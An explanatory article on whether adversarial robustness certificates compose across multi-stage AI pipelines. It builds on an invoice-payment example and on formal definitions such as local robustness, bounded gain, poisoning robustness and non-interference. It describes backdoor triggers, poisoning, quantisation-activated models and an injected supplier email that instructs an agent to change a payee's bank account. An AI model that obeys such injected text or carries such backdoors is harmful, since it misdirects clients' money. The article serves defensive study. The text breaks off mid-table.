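# Whether adversarial robustness guarantees compose across AI pipelines

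## What does it mean for a robustness guarantee to hold across a pipeline?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working as intended while someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Most research concerns one model at a time. For example, a researcher might ask whether an attacker can change a trained image classifier's answer by slightly altering the image. For some models, the researcher can prove that no attack within a stated threat model changes a stated output or property. This proof is called a *certificate*. The *threat model* states what the attacker can change, by how much, and at which stages of the system.

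An AI system in use is often a *pipeline*, a chain of stages in which each stage uses the output of earlier ones. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on such systems (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), describes a typical pipeline for answering questions, in which software prepares the user's query, a search component fetches documents, a language model drafts a reply, and further components check the draft before the user sees it. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) starts earlier, with data collection and cleaning, and continues through training and testing to deployment. Attackers can interfere both before and after a model exists, so a guarantee for the whole system has to cover both periods.

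Any of these stages may have its own certificate. An *end-to-end guarantee* is stronger because it certifies the pipeline's final output even when every stage in the threat model may be attacked at once. The problem of composition is whether certificates for single stages can be combined into an end-to-end guarantee, and under what further conditions.

### An invoice service

Suppose a company pays suppliers' invoices on behalf of its clients. Invoices arrive by email as scanned pages, and a classifier marks each one either "pay" or "hold", which means a person must review it. To build the classifier, the company gathered several years of suppliers' documents and had its accounts staff label them. The collection is too large for one computer, so several machines share the training. Each machine computes a change to the model, called an update, to fit its own share of the documents, and sends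 it to a central server. The server averages the updates to revise the model, then sends the new model back for another round.

After training, engineers compress the classifier so that it takes less computation to run. They use quantisation, which stores a model's internal numbers at lower precision, typically as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. The compressed version sorts incoming invoices.

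When an invoice is marked "pay", a search program fetches related documents from the company's files: the purchase order, the contract, and recent emails from the supplier. An agent then reads the invoice and these documents. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model, carries out the action specified in the model's output, and includes the result in the next prompt. This agent can look up and change a supplier's bank details, and it can send money.

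A dishonest supplier, or an accomplice with the right access, could interfere at every stage.

| Stage | What the attacker would control | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | Some of the invoices in the training collection | Data poisoning |
| Training on several machines | One or more machines, and so the updates they send | Model poisoning by a Byzantine worker |
| Compressing the classifier | The model, or the compression software, before the company receives it | Supply-chain attack |
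| Sorting a new invoice | The scanned page | Evasion |
| Retrieving papers | An email or contract in the company's files | Poisoning of the document store |
| Paying | Any text that reaches the agent, the invoice included | Prompt injection |

Most of this vocabulary is standard. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets it out and is the current final edition of the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November, with a new index of attacks on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

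### The attacks in plain words

An *evasion attack* changes the input of a finished model. The supplier retouches a few pixels of the scan so that a person sees the same invoice, but the classifier switches from "hold" to "pay". The supplier does not need to know how the classifier works. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers who can only submit inputs and see the answers have usually needed fewer than a thousand tries. They don't need clever mathematics either. In one case from the taxonomy, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that someone had cropped, masked or blurred to get past it. A certificate that proves robustness to faint pixel changes does not cover a cropped page.

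A *poisoning attack* changes the data from which a developer trains a model. Here the supplier sends doctored invoices months ahead and waits for the company to train on them. The accounts staff assign the labels, but that may not stop the attack, because some poisoning attacks work with correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues call these clean-label attacks and give malware detection as a realistic setting, since anyone can submit a file to a shared threat database and antivirus tools then label it.

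*Backdoor* attacks, a form of poisoning, bear directly on composition because the harm comes from the training data and a later input together. The poisoned documents carry a distinctive mark, such as a small stamp in one corner, and the classifier learns to associate the stamp with "pay". The supplier later puts the stamp on a fraudulent invoice. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. An auditor who examines only the training collection finds some invoices with an odd stamp, while one who tests only the finished classifier on ordinary invoices finds nothing wrong.

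A *Byzantine worker* is a machine in a distributed computation that may send arbitrary values. The definition doesn't specify whether the machine is broken or under an attacker's control, so that a proof can cover the worst case. A Byzantine worker can do more than poisoned data can, because it can skip the ordinary training procedure and send the server any update. Poisoned data, such as a doctored invoice, affects the model only through that procedure, which limits what it can do. Researchers have designed "Byzantine-resilient" rules for combining updates on the server, most of which try to identify and exclude malicious updates. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get around these rules by adding constraints to their search for a harmful update.

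*Prompt injection* is text in the data a language model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, a weakness similar to the one behind decades-old attacks that insert database commands into web forms. In the invoice service, a supplier's email might contain a line saying that the supplier has changed banks and instructing the agent to change the account number before paying. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection because a third party, not the user, writes the text. They also cite work in which a single poisoned document in a searchable store was enough to steer a model's answers.

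That email is a *side input*, meaning data an attacker can reach that enters the pipeline after the first stage. It never passes through the invoice classifier, so even a flawless certificate for the classifier would not make the email less dangerous.

Compression is a less familiar point of attack. Quantised models inherit the weaknesses of the originals, and the loss of precision can amplify errors. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers can also deliberately prepare a language model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once someone quantises it, so inspecting the original is falsely reassuring.

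### Two meanings of "distributed"

People call an AI system distributed either because its computation runs on many machines or because many organisations control its parts, and the two meanings are easily confused. Ten servers owned and run by one company distribute only the computation. When a developer downloads another firm's model and adapts it on a laptop, control is divided even though the computation runs on one machine. Federated learning, in which separate clients keep their own data and send only updates to a server, can involve both.

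Control of an AI pipeline is now usually divided among several organisations. Vassilev and colleagues observe that with generative AI, more than with older predictive systems, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. Usually nobody controls all the data behind a large general-purpose model, because many datasets are lists of links to other people's servers. An attacker may be able to buy some of the linked web domains and swap the content. Banerjee and colleagues say a threat model has to settle whether to trust each party, including hardware makers, cloud platforms, software developers, and the separate owners of training data, models and user queries. The invoice company may own its classifier, but its suppliers write the documents, a cloud firm may own the machines, and the language model inside the agent probably comes from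 another company.

When computation is spread out, a proof typically needs a limit on how many machines misbehave, and a single owner can at least take steps to stay within that limit. But when control is spread out, one party's proof may rest on a condition that only another party can check. For example, the invoice company can state that its agent is safe provided nobody planted a backdoor in the language model, but it has no practical way to find out whether anyone did.

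### Certificates and tests

Suppose two teams both report that the invoice classifier withstands small changes to a scanned page. One team produced thousands of altered invoices and found none that turned "hold" into "pay". The other proved that no alteration below a stated size can do it. The first result depends on which attacks the team thought to try. The second covers every attack within the threat model, including those nobody has invented yet, but gives no assurance about attacks outside it.

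The distinction matters in practice because Vassilev and colleagues report that many recent defences against evasion failed once attackers adapted to them, including thirteen that a single group of researchers circumvented. Tests can still close off many routes of attack and make attacks harder, but they go out of date as attacks improve, which is why Vassilev and colleagues favour continued evaluation after deployment. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

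Certifying every stage of a pipeline is difficult because some methods reduce the model's accuracy or certify only a portion of its inputs, and others do not scale to large networks. Vassilev and colleagues note that designers in cryptography can often prove security under stated conditions, while the algorithms widely used in modern AI have no comparable proofs. A realistic invoice service might therefore have a certificate for its classifier and only test results for its agent. The company would then have only test-based confidence in the final payment, however good the classifier's proof.

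### What a proof about the whole requires

Even if every stage of the invoice service has a certificate, which is a generous assumption, each certificate is conditional. It guarantees that the stage's output has a certain property if the stage's input stays within certain limits and the attacker does no more than the threat model allows. (The formal definitions of robustness differ over which limits and which property.) Given all these certificates, what else must be proved to show that no attacker within the combined threat model can send a client's money to the wrong account?

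A robustness guarantee holds across a pipeline only if what is proved about each component satisfies the assumptions of the proof about the next. The classifier's certificate guarantees that a label will not change, but a proof about the agent would have to start from some fact about the text the agent reads. The proofs must also cover every input to the pipeline, including side inputs, and apply to the system that is actually running. A certificate for the classifier before compression does not cover the compressed version on the company's servers, because its weights are different.

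An attacker may also act in several places at once. A certificate for a finished classifier usually takes the training as given, and a certificate for training may cover only how the model treats unaltered invoices, so the stamped invoice can fall outside both. Banerjee and colleagues sketch a longer chain that runs through the hardware. A prompt injection triggers a bug in a software library, which makes the computer access the same rows of memory repeatedly. This flips bits in neighbouring rows, where the model's parameters happen to be stored, and the altered model misclassifies its input. Each step was already known. They argue more broadly that combining known attacks lets an attacker succeed with less access than an isolated attack would need, and here someone who can only send text ends up changing the model's parameters. A threat model for the classifier that rules out parameter tampering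 because outsiders cannot reach the hardware would be wrong for this pipeline, even if it were reasonable for the classifier alone.

Research on combining defences has so far been largely experimental. Sharma and colleagues surveyed 35 defences, integrated 11 of them into a common framework, and examined about 700 combinations. They ask separately whether a defence fits into a pipeline, meaning that the next stage can use its output, and whether defences can work side by side without seriously weakening one another or the system. The answer to the second question depended on the stage at which a defence acts and on the order of defences within a stage. Because these results are measurements of tested defences, they cannot establish a guarantee, but they are evidence against the idea that protections simply accumulate. The framework also rests on the assumption that combining threats produces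 no new class of attack beyond what the combined defences already handle. That assumption is reasonable in an experiment, but an end-to-end guarantee would require proving it.

Finally, the properties proved for the stages have to imply the outcome the company cares about. A classifier that marked every invoice "pay" would be perfectly robust, since no change to the page could alter its output, but it would let every fraudulent invoice through to the agent.

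## Which formal definitions of robustness are available?

The formal definitions compare two runs of a stage, one ordinary and one attacked, and require the results to agree, or nearly agree, as long as the attack stays within a stated limit. Most don't require the results to be correct, so a classifier that marks every invoice "pay" satisfies those definitions.

### Local robustness

Write x for a scanned invoice, stored as a list of pixel values, and F(x) for the label the classifier gives it. The classifier has *local robustness* at x, for a distance ε, if

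F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In words, every page within distance ε of this page gets the same label. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) state the definition in this form in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and the choice of norm matters as much as ε. If the norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the attacker may change every pixel slightly but may not blacken even one small patch.

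A certificate for one invoice does not cover the next, so the service needs a new certificate for each invoice that arrives. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to be easy to certify, defines a certifiable classifier as one that comes with a program for computing a *certified radius* for any given input. This radius is a distance from the input, greater than zero, within which the label cannot change.

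Finding the largest such radius exactly is hard. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, deciding local robustness is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm is efficient in every case. Practical certifiers may therefore fail to certify some robust inputs, but they must be *sound*, which means they never certify an input that is not robust. Mangal and colleagues point out that a certifier is unsound if it certifies a page marked "hold" when another page within ε of it is marked "pay", even if it declines to certify the second page.

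No useful classifier is locally robust at every possible input. Someone could turn a genuine invoice into a fraudulent one through a long series of edits, each smaller than ε. If the label cannot change at any step, both invoices get the same label. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) concludes more generally that the network would have to give the same output for all inputs. According to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), one way to avoid this is to leave a strip between two classes where either label is acceptable. The invoice service could send pages in that strip to a person.

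### Bounded gain

Before it picks a label, a classifier computes a score for each class. Write f(x) for the list of scores. A stage has *gain* at most L if

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

Lipschitz continuity limits how far a stage's output can move when its input changes. If the Lipschitz constant L, or gain, is 3, the output moves at most three times as far as the input. A stage can satisfy this bound at every input and still give different outputs for different inputs. The definition also suits stages that produce no label, such as a program that straightens a crooked scan.

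A bound L on gain can yield a certified radius. Suppose "hold" scores 0.8, "pay" scores 0.2, and L is 2, so neither score can change by more than twice the size of the change to the page. A change of size r can lower one score and raise the other by at most 2r each, which narrows the 0.6 gap between them by at most 4r. The label is therefore safe for any r below 0.15. However, L is only an upper limit, and if the true gain is much smaller than the bound the designers can prove, the certified radius is needlessly small.

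### Which input definitions imply which

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions of robustness that researchers had been using, sometimes without saying which one they meant. Each is a condition on every input x′ within ε of a given input x.

| Definition | Condition on every x′ within ε of x |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the highest score |
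| Strong classification robustness | The score of the correct class is above a number η |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because the input moves by at most ε. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the output to jump by δ after an arbitrarily small change to the input, and no L is large enough to bound such a jump. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, because every other class then scores below 0.5. With η at 0.4, the correct class could score 0.42 while another scores 0.45.

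Satisfying either of the two definitions about classes doesn't guarantee satisfying either of the two about distances, or vice versa. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a digit recogniser that gives a blurred image a 51% chance of being a 7. A slight change to the image that raises this to 91% keeps the label the same but changes the output a lot. A slight change that lowers it to 49% switches the label to 9 but barely changes the output. The definitions tend to agree for confident predictions, because the output has to change a lot before another class scores highest.

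Casadio and colleagues also used a program called Marabou to check small networks against every definition except strong classification robustness, using 200 test images each of clothing and traffic signs. Networks trained for Lipschitz robustness met the standard definition on 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs, far more than networks trained in other ways. Based on these results, they recommend training for a stronger property in order to verify a weaker one. The results are less impressive than they look because the test of the standard definition was loose. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, Lipschitz robustness would imply δ = 1, but the test allowed δ = 10. None of the networks met the Lipschitz definition on any image, and those trained for it kept the correct label on only 34% of the clothing images and 4.5% of the traffic signs.

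### Robustness to poisoning

For attacks on training, the dataset becomes an input too. Write f(D, x) for the label that invoice x receives from a classifier trained on the collection D. The training procedure is *robust to poisoning* at x, for a distance ρ, if

f(D′, x) = f(D, x) for every dataset D′ with d(D, D′) ≤ ρ.

The classifier would have given this invoice the same label if the company had trained it on any other collection of documents within distance ρ. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) measures the distance d between two collections as the smallest number of documents that must be inserted or removed to turn the first into the second, so swapping a genuine invoice for a doctored one counts as two. Inserted documents may have any content.

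*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) instead measures distance by the size of each change, so an attacker may alter every training sample but may change each value only slightly. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calls an attack bounded if the size of each change is limited, and unbounded if it changes a few samples without such a limit. A supplier who mails in twenty fabricated invoices makes an unbounded attack, while an archivist who faintly retouches every stored scan makes a bounded one. A certificate that covers the supplier's attack generally would not cover the archivist's, because the archivist has altered far more than twenty documents.

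Certificates against unbounded attacks date from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), a method that splits the training set into parts by a fixed rule, trains a separate classifier on each part, and takes a vote among the classifiers. Inserting or removing one training example affects only one vote, so an attacker must insert or remove many examples to overturn a large majority. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions.

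The same x appears on both sides of the equation, so a certificate for a clean invoice does not cover the same invoice with a backdoor trigger stamped on it.

### Non-interference

The definitions so far limit the size of an attack, which makes little sense for an email, since adding the word "not" is a tiny edit. *Non-interference* drops the limit. Researchers at SRI, a research institute, developed the idea for computer security, where the usual aim was to stop secret data from influencing what the public could see. To protect an action from tampering, put untrusted data in the place of the secrets. Let t be the trusted inputs, such as the company's instructions, let u be the untrusted ones, such as a supplier's email, and let P(t, u) be the protected output, such as the account that receives the money. Non-interference means that

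P(t, u′) = P(t, u) for every t and every pair u, u′.

The supplier may rewrite the email from beginning to end, and the money still goes to the same account.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a definition for agents has to compare probabilities. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) does this for a small programming language in which a program can prompt a model and run the code it writes. Its definition lets untrusted data affect whether the program finishes. Suppose that with one email the agent always pays account A, and with another it pays A 90% of the time and otherwise never finishes. These cases are compatible because they would be identical if the unfinished runs ended in payments to A. If the remaining 10% were payments to account B, the program would violate the definition. In general, two sets of outcome probabilities are compatible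 if a single set, adding up to no more than 1, is at least as large as both at every outcome. In the case with payments to B, that set would need at least 1 for A and 0.1 for B, which add up to 1.1.

*AgentSecBench* (2026) points out that a language model on its own cannot be expected to satisfy non-interference, because its next word depends on both trusted and untrusted text. Any guarantee has to come from the software around the model.

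A useful agent also cannot satisfy full non-interference. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, observes that an agent asked to pay an invoice must pay the amount on the invoice, which an attacker may have written. Dongol proposes a weaker requirement, relative integrity, which compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and reads untrusted text as data but never obeys it. Given the same trusted inputs, anything an attacker can make the real agent do must be something that some untrusted content could make the reference agent do. If an invoice gets the agent to "also pay Mallory £1000", the agent violates relative integrity, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. But the definition allows an invoice to change the payee to Mallory, since an invoice could have named Mallory as payee from the start. The invoice company fears this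 kind of fraud most, so it would need a further safeguard, such as a fixed list of payees.

### The end-to-end guarantee

Let a₁, …, aₙ be the attacks on the n stages of a pipeline, let A₁, …, Aₙ be the sets of attacks that the threat model allows at each stage, and write 0 for no attack. If P is the protected final output, the end-to-end guarantee is

P(a₁, …, aₙ) = P(0, …, 0) for every a₁ in A₁, …, aₙ in Aₙ.

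Lorenz and colleagues define robustness for two stages, training and prediction, which they treat as a single function f. They require f(D′, x′) = y for every allowed pair of dataset D′ and input x′, where y is the correct label. Because this definition includes correctness, the classifier that always outputs "pay" would fail it on any fraudulent invoice.

A certificate for a single stage typically lets one attack vary and sets the others to 0. Even together, such certificates for every stage are weaker than an end-to-end guarantee. Suppose an alarm freezes all payments when two readings, a and b, add up to more than 1. Both are normally 0, but one attacker can add 0.6 to a and another can add 0.6 to b. Neither attacker can trigger the alarm alone, so a certificate against each one is correct. If both attack at once, the total reaches 1.2 and the alarm freezes all payments.

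To close the gap, one of the certificates has to hold whatever the other attacker does. The proof is then a chain of two equalities:

P(a, b) = P(0, b) = P(0, 0).

The second equality is the ordinary certificate against attacks on b. The first requires that tampering with a makes no difference even when b is already under attack. The alarm fails this requirement because, with b at 0.6, the same addition to a crosses the limit. For the invoice classifier, the chain is f(D′, x′) = f(D, x′) = f(D, x). It requires a poisoning certificate at the altered page x′ and local robustness for the classifier trained on clean data, which the company may never have had.

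Separate guarantees can also be insufficient when they cover different harms at the same stage. Dongol pairs relative integrity with relative security, which requires that the real system leak only information that the reference system also allows to leak. For example, a system might reveal a secret and carry out some action in every run, while the reference can do either but never both in the same run. The system satisfies each requirement separately, because one run of the reference includes the leak and another includes the action. It fails Dongol's joint requirement, relative robustness, because no single run of the reference includes both.

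### When an unchanged label is too little

Suppose the classifier gives a fraudulent invoice a "hold" score of 0.9. The supplier retouches the scan and the score falls to 0.6. With two classes, "hold" is still the predicted label, so the certificate of local robustness is still correct. But a later stage uses the score, which the certificate doesn't cover. That stage freezes a supplier's account only when the "hold" score is at least 0.7, so it now leaves the account open.

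Two of the definitions that Casadio and colleagues compared would have ruled this out. Strong classification robustness with η = 0.7 keeps the score above the later threshold, and standard robustness with δ = 0.2 keeps it from falling below 0.7. Casadio and colleagues advise against class-based definitions, including strong classification robustness, because they can be impossible to satisfy near the boundary between two classes. That is good advice for training a classifier in isolation, but when the next stage of a pipeline has a fixed threshold, the next proof requires a guarantee about that threshold, even if the classifier can meet it for only some invoices.

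### Guarantees that compare runs

An auditor can check some requirements one run at a time. If the agent must never pay without a purchase order, the log of a single run is enough to tell whether that run broke the rule. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call this kind of requirement a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run. Checking non-interference requires comparing runs. If a log shows a payment to account A, the auditor also needs to know where the money would have gone if the email had been different. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. The robustness definitions above all compare runs in this way.

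Local robustness is a borderline case. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classes it as an ordinary safety property because x is given in advance. A verifier can compute F(x) once and compare the label of each altered page with it. The same applies to poisoning when D and x are given. In a working pipeline, however, the invoice and the archive may already have been altered, and then nobody can look up what the unattacked run would have produced.

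A property that compares runs can still be provable. If two runs are enough to expose any violation, as with bounded gain, an engineer can place two copies of the system side by side and treat them as one larger system with an ordinary safety property. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this works for any fixed number of runs, and *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies it to neural networks. However, doubling the size of the network makes an already hard verification problem harder.

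Hyperproperties can be hard to compose. For trace properties, engineers can use a principle from Abadi and Lamport to work out from the parts' specifications whether the whole system meets its own. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, showed that this principle does not apply to a family of security properties that require certain alternative runs to be possible, for example that any public output could have occurred with any secret input. These properties generally still hold when systems are connected in sequence, but not when outputs return as inputs. The invoice service is sequential as far as the search program, then becomes a loop because the result of each action by the agent goes into its next prompt. McLean's result does not automatically extend to bounded gain, which does not require alternative runs to exist.

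Replacing a part with a more specific version can also break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret does only what the original could have done, but it reveals the secret. This problem does not affect requirements that a finite set of partial runs can refute, such as bounded gain.

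Even the small allowance for programs that never finish can make a combined system insecure. Garby and colleagues examined CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents, in which a secret could determine whether a security check blocked a run. That reveals at most one bit, which definitions of this type permit. But CaMeL ran inside an ordinary retry loop, so an attacker could repeat the attack and extract the whole secret bit by bit. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two secure systems running in parallel can form an insecure one if secrets may affect whether public computation makes progress. The stricter definition, which forbids that influence, composes well.

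The table below compares the definitions. In its last column, "probabilistic" means that the guarantee itself holds only with some probability. Examples are certificates from randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, and the bounds that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) attributes to training on random subsets of the data. Garby and colleagues' theorem holds with certainty, although it is about the probabilities of an agent's outputs.

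| Definition | What the attacker may change | How change is measured | What must stay fixed | Certain or probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | One input to a finished model | Distance from the original input | The label | Certain with deterministic bounds; probabilistic with smoothing |
| Bounded gain | Any input to the stage | Distance between two inputs | The limit L on output change relative to input change | Certain if L is a proven bound |
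| Robustness to poisoning | The training data | Number of insertions and removals, or size of the change to each sample | The prediction for one given input | Certain with some deterministic methods; probabilistic with random subsets |
| Non-interference | All untrusted data | No limit on size | The protected output, or its probabilities | Certain, sometimes with an allowance for runs that never finish |
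| End-to-end guarantee | Everything in the threat model, at all stages at once | A measure for each stage | The pipeline's protected final output | Either, depending on the proofs behind it |

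## When can the certificates of successive stages be combined into one?

Certificates are easiest to combine when an attacker can alter only the pipeline's first input and each stage reads only the previous stage's output. The proof then has to track only the size of the change as it moves down the pipeline, using two numbers for each stage. The gain limits how much the stage can magnify a change. The *margin* is the largest change to the stage's input that its certificate covers.

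### The gain-and-margin rule

Suppose three programs process a scanned invoice in turn. A straightening program corrects the angle of the page, a measuring program reduces the page to a list of measurements, and a classifier turns those measurements into scores and a label. The straightening program has a gain of 2, but only for changes smaller than its margin of 0.4, since a larger change might make it turn the page upside down. The measuring program has a gain of 3 and a margin of 0.6. The classifier keeps its label as long as the measurements change by less than 0.9, and its scores have a gain of 0.5.

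If a supplier changes the scan by e, the straightened page changes by at most 2e, and the measurements change by at most 3 × 2e = 6e. For every certificate to apply, e must be below 0.4, 2e must be below 0.6, and 6e must be below 0.9.

| Stage | Gain | Margin | Product of earlier gains | Limit on the change to the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightening | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Measuring | 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 |
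| Classifying | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6 | 0.15 |

The strictest limit is 0.15, so no smaller change to the scan can alter the label. Every stage has a margin of at least 0.4, so a company that used the smallest margin for the whole pipeline would overstate its robustness by a factor of more than 2.5. For example, a change of 0.2 stays within the first two margins but could reach the classifier as a change of 1.2, which exceeds the classifier's margin. The proof doesn't cover that case, although this doesn't mean a successful attack exists.

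In general, if the stages have gains g₁, g₂, … and margins m₁, m₂, …, a change of size e reaches stage i with a size of at most e · g₁ · … · gᵢ₋₁. The combined certificate covers every e smaller than

B = minimum over all stages i of mᵢ / (g₁ · … · gᵢ₋₁),

where the product counts as 1 for the first stage. The gain of the last stage never appears in B because no later stage receives its output.

The order of the stages therefore matters, because a stage that shrinks changes helps every stage after it. Suppose three image filters have the gains and margins above and can run in any order. If the filter with gain 0.5 ran first, followed by those with gains 2 and 3, the limits would be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and B would be 0.6 instead of 0.15.

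Neighbouring stages must also measure distance the same way. Suppose the measuring program's gain limits the largest change to any one measurement, while the classifier's margin is a Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). With 10,000 measurements, the Euclidean distance can be 100 times the largest single change, so the designers would have to divide the classifier's margin by 100 before applying the rule.

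Gains can be multiplied even when each holds only within a limited region of inputs. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) does this by passing a limit on the inputs from each layer of a network to the next. The margins of the straightening and measuring programs likewise keep the altered page inside the region where each gain is valid.

### Layers of a single network

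A neural network is a chain of layers, and researchers have tested the rule most thoroughly at this scale. In a plain ReLU network, each layer's gain holds for all inputs, so only the final margin (the gap between the winning score and its rivals) matters. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) presented a program that multiplies the layers' gains and compares the product with this margin. They proved it correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, for networks of any depth whose layers have no constant terms.

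The certificates can be close to the best possible. Tobler and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits, using a method that keeps gains low. Their program certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images against changes of size 0.3. When they attacked the same network, 97.46% of its answers survived, so the true proportion of robust answers lies between the two figures. The result was much weaker for small colour photographs, where 57.7% of the network's answers were correct and 35.95% were both correct and certified against changes of size 0.141.

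The rule also requires each gain to be a true upper limit. Many certifiers estimate gains with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, and an underestimated gain makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues found a related bug in an earlier certifier. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged but made the software compute tiny gains. It then reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58, but attacks at that distance succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

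### Why the combined bound can be far too cautious

For example, one stage might double the first of two numbers and divide the second by ten, and the next might divide the first by ten and double the second. As matrices, these are diag(2, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 2). Each has a gain of 2, so multiplying the gains gives a bound of 4. But together the stages multiply both numbers by 0.2, so the true combined gain is 0.2. If a classifier with a margin of 1 came next, the bound would certify only input changes below 0.25, although the pipeline could withstand any change below 5.

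The bound is loose because the change that one stage magnifies most is one that the other shrinks. Multiplying the gains assumes that a single change can be the worst case for every stage. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) notes that the product may be too large even when each gain is the smallest correct value for its stage. Measuring the individual stages more accurately therefore can't remove the looseness.

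Analysing stages together can give a tighter bound than multiplying their separate Lipschitz bounds. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) finds that the product of the layers' separate bounds is the worst of the bounds it compares. The paper gets better bounds by multiplying neighbouring layers' matrices before measuring the size of the result, so that opposing effects can cancel. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product of separate bounds arguably the most popular bound for large networks because it is easy to compute, but says it can be overly conservative. For instance, it ignores that the slope of a ReLU unit always lies between 0 and 1.

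Joint analysis is harder to arrange when a pipeline's components have different owners. Under the gain-and-margin rule, a supplier can publish two numbers and keep its component secret. A tighter bound requires someone to examine both components together, and to do so again whenever either one changes.

### Transformers with bounded gain

The transformer, the network design behind most language models, poses a more basic difficulty because its standard attention layers have no finite gain over all inputs. These layers mix information between tokens (words or pieces of words), using weights computed by multiplying the tokens' numerical representations. Because the layer multiplies parts of its input by one another, larger input values can make it more sensitive, just as the slope of x² grows with x. Designers can replace the multiplication with a squared distance between tokens. According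 to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the resulting bound no longer depends on the size of the input values, but it still depends on the length of the text.

Transformers also contain residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer has a gain of 1, the sum can have a gain of 2, and fifty such layers can have a combined gain of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum with a weighted average, which keeps the gain at 1 if the layer's own gain is 1. They also rescaled attention, limited the size of its inputs, and reduced any oversized weights after every training step.

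Newhouse and colleagues' largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text. With its gain kept below 10, the model was right 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. To match the ordinary model, they had to allow larger weights and use four times as much training text, and the proven bound on the gain rose to 10²⁶⁴. If a later stage had a margin of 1, the combined certificate would then cover input changes only up to 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is too small to be useful in practice.

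The true gain may be far smaller than the bound. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in the model with the enormous bound and 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the bound is loose. It is only weak evidence of robustness, because the sample was ordinary text rather than text designed to make the model fail. A much smaller transformer, trained on Shakespeare, had a gain below 2 and still predicted well.

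Scale alone does not seem to be the obstacle. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes image classifiers with certified robustness and billions of parameters, but they don't use attention because its gain is hard to control. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, no transformer was known as of October 2026 to have certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

### A version for language-model pipelines

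*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) avoids this difficulty by leaving the language model uncertified. The certificates cover the more predictable steps around it, such as comparing similarity scores with a threshold or checking an agent's proposed action against written rules. Each step gets a gain and a margin, which Koomullil's composition theorem combines with the same formula for B.

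Koomullil checked the two-stage case in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The written proof for any number of stages hasn't been checked in Lean yet, but it just applies the two-stage result repeatedly, so there is little reason to doubt it. Lean can't establish whether the gains and margins are right for a particular pipeline.

A step that makes a discrete decision gives exactly the same output as long as the change to its input stays within the margin, so its gain is zero in that range. Koomullil illustrates this with a seven-stage pipeline that retrieves documents to answer a question.

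| Stage | Gain | Margin | Product of earlier gains | Limit on the first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | None |
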